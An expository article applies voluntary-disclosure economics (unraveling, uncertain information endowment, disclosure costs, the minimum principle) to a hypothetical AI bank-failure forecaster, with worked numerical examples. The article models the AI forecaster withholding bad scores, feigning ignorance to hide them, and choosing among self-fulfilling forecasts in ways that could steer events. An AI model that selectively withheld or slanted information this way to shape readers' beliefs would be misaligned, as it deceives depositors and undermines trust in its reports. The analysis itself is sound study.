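# When a predictor may not know the answer: uncertainty about its knowledge and the meaning of its silence

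## Why silence is read as bad news when the predictor is known to know

The theory of voluntary disclosure, a branch of information economics, covers people and firms who have information that others want and who can publish or withhold it but cannot lie about it. Economists developed it around 1980 to explain what sellers tell buyers about quality and what companies tell investors about their value. Much of the theory concerns what an audience concludes when it hears nothing, and the same reasoning applies to a forecaster that answers some questions and skips others.

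Suppose a newspaper runs an AI forecaster and asks it whether each bank on a list will fail within a year. The forecaster answers for nearly all of them but publishes nothing about one, and a depositor at that bank has to decide what the silence means.

In this example, the forecaster is the predictor, the party that may have an answer and either publishes it or stays silent, and the depositor is the reader. In the economic papers, the predictor is usually a seller or a firm's manager. Silence, or abstention, means publishing no forecast on a question someone has asked. Bad news is the answer the predictor has reason to withhold, here that the bank will fail. The basic theory assumes verifiable disclosure, which means the predictor can withhold an answer but cannot lie, so readers can trust any answer it publishes. The value of silence is the reader's average estimate of the answer after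 she sees no forecast.

### Why a forecaster might hold back

A seller with a poor product has a reason to keep quiet about it. An AI forecaster has nothing to sell, but its forecast about a bank can change what happens to the bank. The sociologist Robert Merton made the self-fulfilling prophecy famous with the example of a bank run. As *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) retells it, a false rumor of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make a bank with fairly liquid assets insolvent.

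A published forecast can do the work of the rumor. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if it matches what the forecaster believes once it has made that forecast. In their example a newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the prediction when they decide whether to withdraw. If the AI publishes a chance of *q*, the real chance becomes

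*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5 (*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9).

Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% match the chance that results from publishing them. Publishing 50% makes the real chance 47.6%, and publishing 70% makes it 71.8%. A forecaster that kept revising its number to match the consequences would drift to 10% from any start below 60%, and to 90% from any start above. Either forecast would be accurate once published, but the system's choice between them helps determine what happens to the bank. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) raises the concern that any rule for picking among several self-fulfilling answers gives a capable system room to steer events. An operator who shares this concern, or who does not want to start a run on the bank, may prefer that the system print nothing.

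The argument that follows depends only on the direction of the forecaster's motive. The forecaster is designed to favor readers thinking well of the bank, so it has the same role as the seller in the economic models.

### How silence unravels

Suppose the question has a soundness score for an answer instead of a yes or no, from 0 (certain to fail) to 100 (perfectly safe). Before any forecast, the reader considers every score equally likely. The score describes the bank's books and stays the same whatever the predictor publishes. The predictor knows the score, and the reader knows that it does. It aims to keep the reader's estimate of the score as high as it can without lying.

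Suppose the predictor publishes only scores above 90. A reader who sees no score for a bank then knows that it lies between 0 and 90, and estimates it at 45. If the bank's score is 70, publishing it would raise her estimate from 45 to 70, so the predictor does better to publish. The same is true of every score between 45 and 90. But once the predictor publishes those scores too, silence means a score below 45, and the reader's estimate drops to 22.5. The predictor then does better to publish scores between 22.5 and 45, which lowers the estimate to 11.25, then to about 5.6, and so on toward 0. Only a bank that scores exactly 0 has nothing to gain from a published score.

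Economists call this process unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Viscusi on labor markets. With the original yes-or-no question, unraveling takes a single step. The predictor publishes every "will survive" it has, so silence can only mean "will fail".

The halving is special to evenly spread scores, but the conclusion is not. Silence earns the same estimate whatever the true score, while publication earns the score itself. If publishing pays for one bank, it therefore pays for every sounder bank, and a predictor that holds anything back must do so below some threshold *T*. A bank right at the threshold would have to fare equally well either way. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, writes this condition in terms of the average score *x* among banks at or below *T*:

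*T* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*].

No threshold above the bottom of the range can satisfy this condition. Nearly all the scores in that average are below *T* and none is above it, so the average is lower than *T*. Banks just under the threshold would then do better if their scores were published, so *T* cannot be the threshold. If scores are spread evenly, the condition becomes *T* = *T*/2, which holds only at 0.

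### Vague answers and first encounters

Listeners also read bad news into a statement that is true but vague, such as "this bank scores at least 40". *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. If the label claims at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven and charged more. For the same reason, they conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the seller's statement, and the seller, foreseeing this, states the truth in full.

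Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) makes essentially the same argument with a formal game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them, but may not misreport. Since he can always report everything, any report he prefers must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who draws correct inferences cannot be too optimistic on average. Across all possible cases, her estimates after his chosen reports must average to her initial estimate, as must her estimates after full disclosure. Since the former are never lower than the latter and the averages are equal, the estimates themselves are equal. The salesman's reports therefore hide nothing relevant to her purchase. A vague report could help a weak product only by lowering the buyer's estimate of a stronger one that shared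 the report, and the stronger product's seller would have disclosed everything instead.

Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". Even if she can take in only some of the data, there is an equilibrium in which she keeps this attitude. The salesman reports the most favorable items, up to that limit, and she assumes that each unreported item is no better than the worst one he reported.

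Grossman's buyers don't need a track record to interpret the seller's silence, because they can work out what it means from the seller's incentives alone. He stresses that they have never dealt with the seller before and never will again, a case he chose because it gives the seller the greatest temptation to mislead. A depositor who has never used the AI forecaster could likewise interpret a single abstention, if she knows what the forecaster knows and what its motives are.

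If depositors reason as Grossman's buyers do, printing nothing will not spare the bank, because they will withdraw their money when the forecast "this bank will fail" is withheld, just as they would if it were published. Heitzig, by contrast, treats an oracle's refusal to answer as a "no-information baseline", the chance of the event given that people have learned nothing from the oracle. That works if the refusal doesn't depend on the answer, as when a newspaper bars its forecaster from all questions about banks, but not if the forecaster answers for every bank except the weak ones.

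### A case in which the steps took time

In the score example, the predictor and the reader work through the rounds in their heads before anyone publishes anything. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) describes an industry where similar rounds took place over many months. In 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, then the main American financial newspaper, began a quarterly supplement on streetcar companies. No law required these companies to report their earnings, and the supplement gave them a trusted place to do so at little cost. About 75% disclosed earnings in the first issue, in March 1895, and nearly all did by the eighth, in November 1896. With each issue, the companies that still didn't disclose were on average less profitable than the previous holdouts, because the more profitable holdouts kept deciding to disclose.

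Bourveau and colleagues attribute the slow start to companies following the chain of inferences only part of the way. A company that expects others to disclose at random will expect investors to treat silence as average, so it publishes only if it scores above 50 on the scale from 0 to 100. A company that anticipates this behavior publishes above 25, and one that thinks a step further publishes above 12.5. They estimate that companies reasoned more deeply from one supplement to the next. They acknowledge that other models of learning could produce a similar pattern, and they rank the companies by earnings from the final supplement, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. The pattern is still hard to reconcile with immediate unraveling, because a quarter of an industry kept quiet at first even though investors could safely assume that every company knew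 its own earnings.

### What the result needs

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind complete unraveling, some of which concern rival sellers and differences among buyers. Five conditions matter for a forecaster: readers can verify published answers, everyone agrees on which answers are bad, readers infer bad news from silence, publishing is free, and readers know that the predictor is informed. The models in the following sections relax the last two conditions.

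Only some statements can be verified. In Grossman's examples, a buyer can weigh a diamond after the sale and hold the seller to a guarantee, but no third party can check a promise that a product will make her happy. A forecast of bank failure falls between these cases. Nobody can check it on the day it is published. A year later anyone can check a flat "yes" or "no", but neither failure nor survival refutes a forecast of 30%. A soundness score that an auditor could recompute from the bank's accounts comes closer to the kind of verifiable statement the theory assumes.

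Agreement about bad news means that the predictor always gains when the reader's estimate moves in one particular direction, and that the reader knows which. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows why this matters. Its leading counterexample is a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much a product is worth to her. She gains nothing by proving it fully, because the monopolist would then charge exactly that amount, so buyers with quite different valuations can all stay silent. In the bank example, the same problem would arise if depositors could not tell whether the forecaster's operator favored the bank or traders betting against it. Silence might then conceal a very high score as easily as a very low one.

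The reader also has to notice the silence and think about it. Milgrom points out an odd equilibrium in which the buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He excludes it by requiring the buyer to act in her own interest on any report she receives. Real readers can fail for more ordinary reasons. Dranove and Jin mention consumers who do not know that ratings exist, and patients who go on believing that their own doctor is above average. A later section covers how often people draw the inference in experiments.

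The chain depends on publication being free because the gains from publishing shrink each round. In the last rounds, a bank gains a point or less in standing by publishing its score, and even a small publishing cost would outweigh that. Dranove and Jin report the standard finding that when disclosure has a cost, only sellers above some threshold disclose.

The remaining condition is that the reader knows the predictor is informed, and it is the one an AI forecaster seems least likely to meet. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted his apples. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom describes as an extreme form of the idea that reports are checkable. He suggests letting the amount of data the salesman holds vary in a way nobody can verify, but leaves that case aside. Later work took it up, and *Disclosure Games with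 Large Evidence Spaces*, by Jiang, finds a common theme in that work, which is that unraveling fails when the sender may lack evidence and cannot prove that it does. A forecaster that has a score for a bank can publish it, but one that never had a score has no comparable way to prove that to the depositor.

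## How a chance of ignorance keeps silence ambiguous

Managers are often reluctant to publish earnings forecasts, even when publishing one would move the firm's share price without changing its future earnings. If investors knew that the manager had a forecast, unraveling would force the manager to publish it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two explanations, and the relevant one here is that investors do not know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

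In the bank example, the forecaster now lacks a score for some banks. Let *p* be the probability the depositor assigns to a score being missing, and suppose it is the same for sound and weak banks. A forecaster without a score can only stay silent. One with a score can publish it or stay silent, but still cannot lie. The depositor cannot tell the two kinds of silence apart. Printing "no information on this bank" would not help an ignorant forecaster, because one that knows the bank scores 10 could print the same words. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) call this feigning ignorance in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*.

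Smith notes that *p* can also cover a manager who does not care about the share price, or one who has information but no credible way to convey it. For a newspaper's forecaster, it might include a server outage or an editor who cut the item for space. *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) shows that the model still works when the predictor sees only a noisy signal, as long as a higher signal means a higher estimate. The score is then the best estimate anyone could make from that signal, rather than the exact truth.

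### Where the hiding stops

Suppose there are 400 banks and *p* is 25%. The forecaster has no score for 100 of the banks, and the scores of the other 300 are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the forecaster begins by publishing every score it has, silence means only that it has no score, so the depositor estimates an unpublished score at 50, the average for all banks. But then the forecaster does better to hide any score below 50.

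If the forecaster hides all of those, 250 banks have no published score. It knows nothing about 100 of them, which average 50, and the other 150 are weak banks, which average 25. The average over all 250 is 35. Hiding a score of 40 no longer helps, so the forecaster publishes everything above 35, and the average for banks without a published score falls to about 33.4. One more round brings it to 33.3, where it stays. The unpublished group then consists of 100 banks with hidden scores, averaging 16.7, and the 100 unknown banks, averaging 50. Their combined average is 33.3, which is also the score below which the forecaster hides.

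When the depositor knew that the forecaster was informed, the same kind of reasoning continued down to 0. Here the unknown banks keep the average of the silent group from falling that far, so the rounds of reasoning stop a third of the way up the scale.

In general, let *μ* be the prior mean (the reader's estimate before any forecast or silence) and *F*(*T*) the share of scores at or below the threshold *T*. The predictor is silent with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*F*(*T*), and the value of silence is

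*V*(*T*) = [*p* *μ* + (1 − *p*) *F*(*T*) E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*]] / [*p* + (1 − *p*) *F*(*T*)].

The value of silence, *V*(*T*), is a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean below the threshold. The weights are the chance that a silent predictor is ignorant and the chance that it is hiding something. As before, the equilibrium threshold equals the value of silence, so *T* = *V*(*T*).

There is a more convenient way to write that condition. In any group, the amounts by which some members exceed the average must cancel the amounts by which others fall short of it. Since *T* is the average of the silent group,

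*p* (*μ* − *T*) = (1 − *p*) E[max(*T* − *x*, 0)].

The left side of the equation is the excess from unknown banks, and the right side is the shortfall from hidden ones. In the example, on average, the 100 unknown banks lie 16.7 above the threshold and the 100 hidden banks lie 16.7 below it. Jung and Kwon derived an equivalent equation. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski value it because it separates the odds that the predictor is informed from how the scores are spread.

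The equation has only one solution, so there is only one equilibrium. As *T* rises from the bottom of the scale, the left side falls, reaching zero at the prior mean, while the right side grows from zero. The two sides are therefore equal at only one value of *T*, between the bottom of the scale and the prior mean. A larger *p* gives more weight to the left side and less to the right, which raises this value. So a forecaster can hide more when readers think it is more often ignorant.

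A forecaster that gains access to more banks' books publishes more scores, both because it has more of them and because it hides a smaller share.

Hiding scores does not mislead the depositor on average. At *p* = 25%, she estimates 33.3 for the half of banks with no published score, and the other half have published scores averaging 66.7, so her estimates still average 50. The hidden banks gain 16.7 points on average, and the banks the forecaster knows nothing about lose the same amount. An operator who cared only about the average standing of all banks would gain nothing from hiding scores, but the incentive to hide arises once the operator has a particular bad score.

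### The square-root rule

When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the equation has a simple solution. The prior mean is 50. A share *T*/100 of scores lie below the threshold and fall short of it by *T*/2 on average, so the expected shortfall is *T*²/200. The condition becomes

*p* (50 − *T*) = (1 − *p*) *T*²/200,

or, after multiplying out,

(1 − *p*) *T*² + 200 *p* *T* − 10,000 *p* = 0.

The positive root is 100(√*p* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). Because 1 − *p* equals (1 − √*p*)(1 + √*p*), this simplifies to

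*T* = 100 √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

The chance of silence follows by putting this threshold back into the earlier expression:

*p* + (1 − *p*) √*p* / (1 + √*p*) = *p* + √*p* (1 − √*p*) = √*p*.

An ignorant predictor is always silent, so the chance that a silent predictor is ignorant is *p* divided by the chance of silence. That is *p*/√*p*, which is again √*p*.

| Chance of ignorance (*p*) | Threshold, and value of silence | Chance of silence | Chance that a silent predictor is ignorant |
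|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 16.7 | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% | 10% |

In this model, silence lowers the depositor's estimate of a bank unless the forecaster never has a score. Even if the forecaster lacks a score for 81% of banks, so that nine in ten silences are honest, the estimate still falls from 50 to 47.4 after a silence.

Between the table's top and bottom rows, ignorance becomes 25 times rarer, but the chance that a given silence comes from ignorance falls only by a factor of five. That chance would fall to 1% only if the forecaster lacked a score for one bank in 10,000.

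This happens because the threshold falls as well. Suppose *p* fell from 25% to 1% and the forecaster still hid every score below 33.3. Only about 3% of silences would then come from ignorance, and a silent bank would be worth 17.6. The forecaster would therefore do better to publish a score of 20 or 30 than to hide it, and each additional score it published would leave fewer banks with hidden scores in the silent group. By the time the threshold settles at 9.1, ignorance accounts for 10% of silences.

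The 10% chance that the forecaster is ignorant may not comfort the depositor much, since her estimate of the bank's score has dropped to 9.1. More than half of that estimate comes from the chance of ignorance, which contributes 5 points (a tenth of 50). If the forecaster is hiding something, the bank scores about 4.5 on average. She can be quite unsure why the forecaster is silent and still have good reason to move her money.

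The square-root relationship also holds when scores are not spread evenly, as long as they run down smoothly to a worst possible score, with some banks arbitrarily close to it. The expected shortfall then grows roughly with the square of the threshold's distance from that score. For small *p*, that distance and the chance that a silence is honest therefore both shrink roughly in proportion to √*p*.

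The rule fails when many banks share the worst score. Smith sets an exercise with three possible values, which can be adapted to banks by letting a quarter score 0, half score 50 and a quarter score 100. An informed forecaster then publishes the 50s and 100s and hides only the 0s. Publishing the 0s as well cannot be an equilibrium, because readers would then value silence at 50 and the forecaster would gain by hiding a 0. With *p* at 25%, 4% and 1%, the chance that a silent forecaster is ignorant is 57%, 14% and 3.9%. This chance falls nearly fourfold when *p* drops from 4% to 1%, because the forecaster already hides only the worst score and has no threshold left to lower. The newspaper's original question, whether a bank will fail, has only two answers and works the same way. How ambiguous silence remains then depends heavily on how common failure is.

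### The minimum principle

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer showed in 2011 that silence is worth least when the depositor believes the forecaster uses the equilibrium threshold, a result later papers call the minimum principle. With *p* still at 25% and scores evenly spread, silence is worth 50 if she thinks the forecaster hides nothing, and 35 if she thinks it hides scores below 20. The value reaches its minimum of 33.3 if she thinks it uses the equilibrium threshold, which is also 33.3. The value rises back to 35 if she thinks it hides everything below 50, and to 50 if she thinks it never publishes.

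As Kartik and colleagues explain, a higher threshold has two opposite effects. It makes concealment a more likely reason for silence, which lowers the estimate, but it also raises the average of the concealed scores. The first effect is stronger as long as the threshold is below the value of silence, just as a new mark lowers a class average if it is below the current average and raises it if it is above.

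The principle covers every disclosure policy, including strange ones such as hiding only scores between 20 and 60. Kolb and Zhou (2026) give the intuition in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*. In equilibrium, the silent group contains every known score below the group's average and none above it. Any other policy adds an above-average score to the group or removes a below-average one, and either change raises the average.

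So a depositor who knows *p* and the distribution of banks' scores has no good reason to estimate a bank's score below 33.3 when the newspaper is silent about it, even if she has no idea how the newspaper decides what to print. If the newspaper sometimes withholds forecasts for reasons unrelated to their content, her estimate should be higher. When *p* is zero, the principle amounts to Milgrom's "extreme skepticism".

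In equilibrium, the value of silence equals the minimum only if publishing is free. If publishing has a cost, the predictor also withholds some scores that are better than the value of silence, which raises that value above the minimum.

It can also matter whether the evidence has a verifiable date. In Kolb and Zhou's model, a hidden condition switches at random between good and bad, and the sender receives one piece of evidence about it at a random time. If the evidence has a verifiable date, the sender publishes good evidence at once and holds bad evidence until it is old enough that publishing it no longer lowers the reader's estimate. Silence is then worth the minimum at every moment.

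The principle can fail when evidence is undated. Good evidence is worth most when it is fresh, so a sender may hold it for a while and then pass it off as new. This benefits a patient sender if readers start out optimistic. Some silent senders then have good news, so readers value silence above the minimum. An archive that proves when the forecaster produced each score would prevent this.

In Kartik and colleagues' model, a forecaster hides as much when there is a second forecaster as it would alone, as long as publication is free and each draws independent evidence about the same underlying fact. Each forecaster does best by making its own message look as favorable as possible, whatever the other publishes, so its threshold for publishing stays the same. The depositor still gains from having two sources.

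### Bad news from elsewhere

Jung and Kwon point to one way investors can discover concealment. If investors learn bad news from another source, a previously silent manager may release information showing that things are not as bad as investors now fear. Investors can then tell that the manager had been withholding it.

In the example of the 400 banks, the forecaster has stayed silent on 200. If a regulator now announces which of these score 40 or less, the list will contain 40 of the banks the forecaster knows nothing about and all 100 banks whose scores it is hiding. If the forecaster stays silent, depositors will estimate the score of every bank on the list at 17.6. One of the hidden banks scores 25. The forecaster gained by hiding that score when depositors estimated silent banks at 33.3, but now it gains by publishing it.

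The new threshold settles at 13.3, and the forecaster publishes 60 scores it had held back. That leaves 80 listed banks with no published score. The forecaster knows nothing about 40 of them and is hiding the scores of the other 40, so even after the regulator's announcement, its silence about a bank is still as likely to come from ignorance as from concealment.

Good news from outside has no such effect, because it raises the value of silence and gives the forecaster less reason to speak. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya uses this asymmetry to explain why companies' bad announcements tend to cluster when market conditions worsen, while good ones do not.

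The regulator's list in the example came as a surprise, but a predictor may also expect outside news. Acharya and his co-authors find that it then has a reason to wait, because it cannot take back a published score and the news may be so favorable that silence would serve it better. Companies may therefore disclose nothing for a period before an expected public announcement, even when they have fairly good news of their own. A forecaster that knew a regulator's report was due next week might hold back a score that it would otherwise publish today.

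Investors who lose money after a company stays silent may want to sue, but they should have expected the price to fall somewhat, because silence is mildly bad news even when the manager is honest. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (2024) therefore argues that a fall of the expected size is not grounds for a claim. Only an unexpected further drop suggests that the company had withheld earlier bad news.

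### A wider spread of outcomes

In the standard cases, a forecaster does not stay silent more often when banks differ more widely, even though it has worse news to hide. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 40 to 60 instead of from 0 to 100, with *p* still at 25%. The threshold is again a third of the way up the range, now at 46.7, and the forecaster is again silent half the time. Each silence is less damaging in the narrower range because it lowers a bank's estimated score by 3.3 points instead of 16.7.

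Smith proves the same for normally distributed scores. If the threshold stayed fixed below the mean, a wider spread would put more scores beneath it, and the predictor would publish less. But a wider spread also makes the hidden scores worse on average, which reduces the value of silence and lowers the threshold by exactly enough to cancel the first effect.

The average score makes no difference either, provided readers know it. Smith uses this to question the prediction in some studies that more profitable firms disclose more. If everyone knows that a firm is profitable, investors expect more of it, so its manager has the same reasons to publish or hide information as any other manager. By the same logic, a shared belief that regional lenders are weaker than large banks should not make the forecaster silent about them more often. If it is silent about them more often, the likelier explanation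 within this model is that it knows less about them.

A reader can work out *p* from how often a forecaster is silent. With evenly spread scores, the silence rate is √*p* whatever the range, so a forecaster that is silent on half its questions has a *p* of 25%. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski similarly point out that the *p* investors assume can be inferred from the price they settle on after a silence. They also note that Dye takes *p* as known without explaining how investors learned it.

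In a version of the model where managers choose how likely they are to be informed, the frequency of disclosure does change with uncertainty. The firms whose managers forecast least precisely disclose most often, which partly offsets investors' doubts about them. So the result that spread does not matter holds when *p* is fixed and the distribution keeps its shape when stretched. It may not hold for a forecaster whose operator decides how much to spend on finding answers.

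### How often managers hide what they know

Nobody can directly observe what a silent manager knew. In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic fit a model of this kind to companies' annual earnings forecasts to estimate how often silent managers have information. Their model covers several years, and a manager who is informed in one year is likely to be informed in the next. They estimate that some friction prevents disclosure 35% of the time, that managers who have information withhold it 17% of the time, and that 24% of silent managers have something to disclose.

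On these figures, about three in four silent managers have no information to disclose. The simple model with evenly spread values predicts more hiding. With *p* at 35%, informed managers would withhold 37% of the time, and 41% of silent managers would have information. The comparison is rough, because the fitted model is richer and earnings are not evenly spread, but the gap is consistent with Smith's observation that real managers often disclose bad news. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet, whereas the model assumes they care only about today's share price.

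Smith also doubts that earnings forecasts fit the model well, since it is hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about its own earnings. Drug trials fit better because their results can determine what a company is worth and arrive at times outsiders cannot predict. An investor who has heard nothing may therefore be unable to tell whether the company has the results yet.

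## When publishing a forecast is costly

Firms sometimes withhold information that everyone knows they have. Smith mentions the contracts that companies file with the American securities regulator, which often contain redactions. A redaction proves that the company has the information, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. More likely, publishing the information would harm the company, for instance by helping a competitor.

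*Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) studies how a cost of this kind affects sellers who know the quality of their goods. Verrecchia (1983) studies managers and share prices in the same way, and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains Verrecchia's argument step by step. In both Jovanovic's and Verrecchia's models, readers know that the predictor has the answer, but publishing it costs the predictor an amount *c* whatever the answer is.

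### The threshold with a flat cost

The cost has to be in the same units as the reader's estimate. In the bank example, *c* = 10 means that the newspaper would accept a drop of up to 10 points in depositors' estimate of a bank to avoid publishing the bank's score. Publishing a score of *x* is then worth *x* − *c*, while silence is worth the average of the scores the forecaster hides. At the threshold the two are equal:

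*T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*].

With scores evenly spread from 0 to 100, the right side is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. If *c* is 10, the forecaster withholds every score below 20, and depositors estimate a withheld score at 10. When publishing was free, repeated rounds of reasoning lowered the threshold to 0, but now they lower it only to 20. A forecaster that starts by publishing only scores above 90 lowers its threshold to 55, then to 37.5, then to 28.75, and so on toward 20. A bank that scores 15 would gain 5 points from publication, less than the cost of 10.

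If the cost of publishing is high enough, the forecaster withholds even some good news. At *c* = 30 it withholds every score below 60, including some above the average of 50. As Zhu explains, traders then cannot tell whether the manager has bad news or good news that doesn't justify the cost. At *c* = 50 or more the forecaster publishes nothing, so depositors learn nothing from its silence. By contrast, when publishing is free and the only obstacle is that the forecaster may not know the score, the threshold for publishing is always below the average.

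The spread of scores also matters here, though it made no difference when publishing was free. If scores ran only from 40 to 60, a cost of 10 would stop publication, because even the best bank would gain no more than 10 points. On the scale from 0 to 100, the forecaster would still publish four scores in five at the same cost. Like a wider spread, more precise information leads to more publication, because withholding it looks worse. But *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001), a note that extends Verrecchia's model, shows that this may not hold if precise information is more costly to publish. A forecast that names the loans likely to default could do a bank more damage than a score alone.

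The cost of publishing can also fall over time. Zhu notes that this would lower the threshold and might explain why companies report some news late. A newspaper might hold back a weak bank's score today and print it once the bank has found a buyer.

Banks as a group gain nothing from publishing. Depositors' estimates average 50 with or without publication, but publishing four scores in five at 10 points each costs an average of 8 points per bank. Smith points out that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. This calculation leaves out any benefit to depositors from choosing sounder banks. Jovanovic nevertheless concludes that sellers disclose more than is socially optimal even when the information has more than private value, and recommends subsidizing sales without disclosure. He warns that the result may depend on special features of his model, particularly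 the assumption that sellers cannot lie.

### How bad the news is, or whether there is any

If an informed forecaster stays silent because publishing is costly, readers can tell that its news is bad but not how bad. If the forecaster may be ignorant, they can't tell whether there is bad news at all. Silence can still have the same value in both cases. For example, it is worth 10 when an informed forecaster has a publishing cost of 10, and also when a forecaster that publishes for free has a 1 in 81 chance (about 1.2%) of being ignorant.

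When publishing is costly, every silent bank scores below 20. When the forecaster may instead not know the score, eight in nine silent banks score below 10 and the rest could be anywhere on the scale, so about one silent bank in eleven scores above 20. A depositor who is happy with any score above 20 can conclude in the first case that her silent bank falls short. In the second, it would be worth finding out whether the forecaster examined the bank.

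The newspaper's original question, whether a bank will fail, has only two answers, and a cost can then have two different effects. Suppose failure counts as 0, survival counts as 100, and 2% of banks fail. If depositors read silence as failure, the forecaster will publish "will survive" at any cost below 100, so silence will mean failure. If depositors ignore silence, they give a silent bank a 98% chance of survival. Publishing "will survive" adds only 2 points, so any cost above 2 keeps the forecaster silent about every bank, and depositors are right to ignore its silence. For costs between 2 and 100, either reading of silence is therefore correct if depositors adopt it.

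Smith shows that when a cost model has two equilibria, the predictor does at least as well in the one with more silence, whatever its answer. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) argue in *Random Disclosure Costs* that this is also the equilibrium to expect. Suppose depositors take silence as a sign that the bank will fail, and the forecaster asks them to ignore its silence. If publishing costs more than 2, the forecaster would gain from this request whether the bank was going to fail or survive. Depositors therefore learn nothing about the bank from the request, and can reasonably agree to it.

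When silence could have several values, the same argument selects the highest. Bertomeu and colleagues call this a "maximum" principle, in contrast to the minimum principle for free publication. In one of their examples, a fixed cost of 3 allows three equilibria, with silence worth about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. The argument rules out the middle one, in which raising the cost oddly makes the predictor disclose more.

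### Both frictions at once

A forecaster may lack some scores and also pay to publish the ones it has. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation for this case, which in the letters used here is

*p* (*μ* − *T* + *c*) = (1 − *p*) E[max(*T* − *x*, 0)] − (1 − *p*) *F*(*T*) *c*.

The two sides balance as before, but the value of silence is now *T* − *c* instead of *T*. This adds *c* to the excess of each unknown bank and subtracts *c* from the shortfall of each hidden one. The equation reduces to the earlier one for possible ignorance when *c* is zero, and to Verrecchia's condition when *p* is zero.

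If *V* stands for the value of silence, evenly spread scores reduce the equation to

*p* (50 − *V*) = (1 − *p*) (*V*² − *c*²)/200.

When *p* = 25%, a publishing cost of *c* = 10 raises the threshold from 33.3 to 44.1, so the forecaster hides many more scores. The value of its silence, *V*, rises only from 33.3 to 34.1.

The earlier example of 400 banks shows why. The cost of publishing leads the forecaster to hide the scores of 32 more banks, all between 33.3 and 44.1. These scores average 38.7, which is close to what depositors already believed about banks without published scores, so adding the 32 banks to that group barely changes its average.

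| Chance of ignorance (*p*) | Cost (*c*) | Threshold | Value of silence | Chance of silence | Chance that a silent predictor is ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20% | 0% |
| 25% | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 10 | 44.1 | 34.1 | 58% | 43% |
| 1% | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 10 | 23.2 | 13.2 | 24% | 4% |

The cost matters more when the forecaster is rarely ignorant. At *p* = 1%, the cost raises the value of silence by nearly half, from 9.1 to 13.2, but cuts the chance that a silent forecaster is ignorant from 10% to 4%. A depositor who learns that publishing is expensive should think somewhat better of a silent bank, but be less ready to believe that the forecaster knows nothing about it.

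### Ignorance as an infinite cost

The joint equation keeps the two frictions separate. Bertomeu and colleagues go further and treat both as versions of a single one, a random cost that the predictor knows and the reader does not. The predictor publishes if its answer minus its cost is at least the value of silence, so

*V* = E[*x* | *x* < *V* + *c*],

where *c* may now differ from one predictor to the next. If everyone has the same cost, this is Verrecchia's model. If the cost is infinite with probability *p* and otherwise zero, it is the model of possible ignorance. A forecaster with an infinite cost never publishes, whatever the score, so depositors can learn no more from its silence than from that of a forecaster with no score.

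The framework also covers less extreme costs. With evenly spread scores, the value of silence is the square root of the average squared cost, as long as even the highest cost leaves some scores worth publishing. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 0 or 20. The average cost is still 10, but silence is worth 14.1 instead of 10, and the forecaster is silent 24% of the time instead of 20%. It withholds scores below 14.1 when the cost is 0 and below 34.1 when the cost is 20, and the higher scores withheld in the second case raise the average of the silent group.

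Bertomeu and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed costs. More uncertainty about the cost reduces disclosure if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large enough. When costs are random, the threshold for publishing also varies with the cost, so a reader who sees a published score of 16 cannot infer that the forecaster would publish every score of 30.

### Costs that do not stop unraveling

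Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure is possible even when disclosure is costly, although economists often say that a cost prevents it. If the worst possible answer is worth 0, full disclosure is an equilibrium whenever the cost never exceeds the value of the answer. A flat cost of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because some banks score less than 10, but a cost equal to a tenth of the score does. Every bank then keeps 90% of its score by publishing, which beats the 0 it would get if depositors assumed the worst. With evenly spread scores, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, because a bank at any threshold *T* would keep 0.9*T* by publishing and only 0.5*T* by staying silent.

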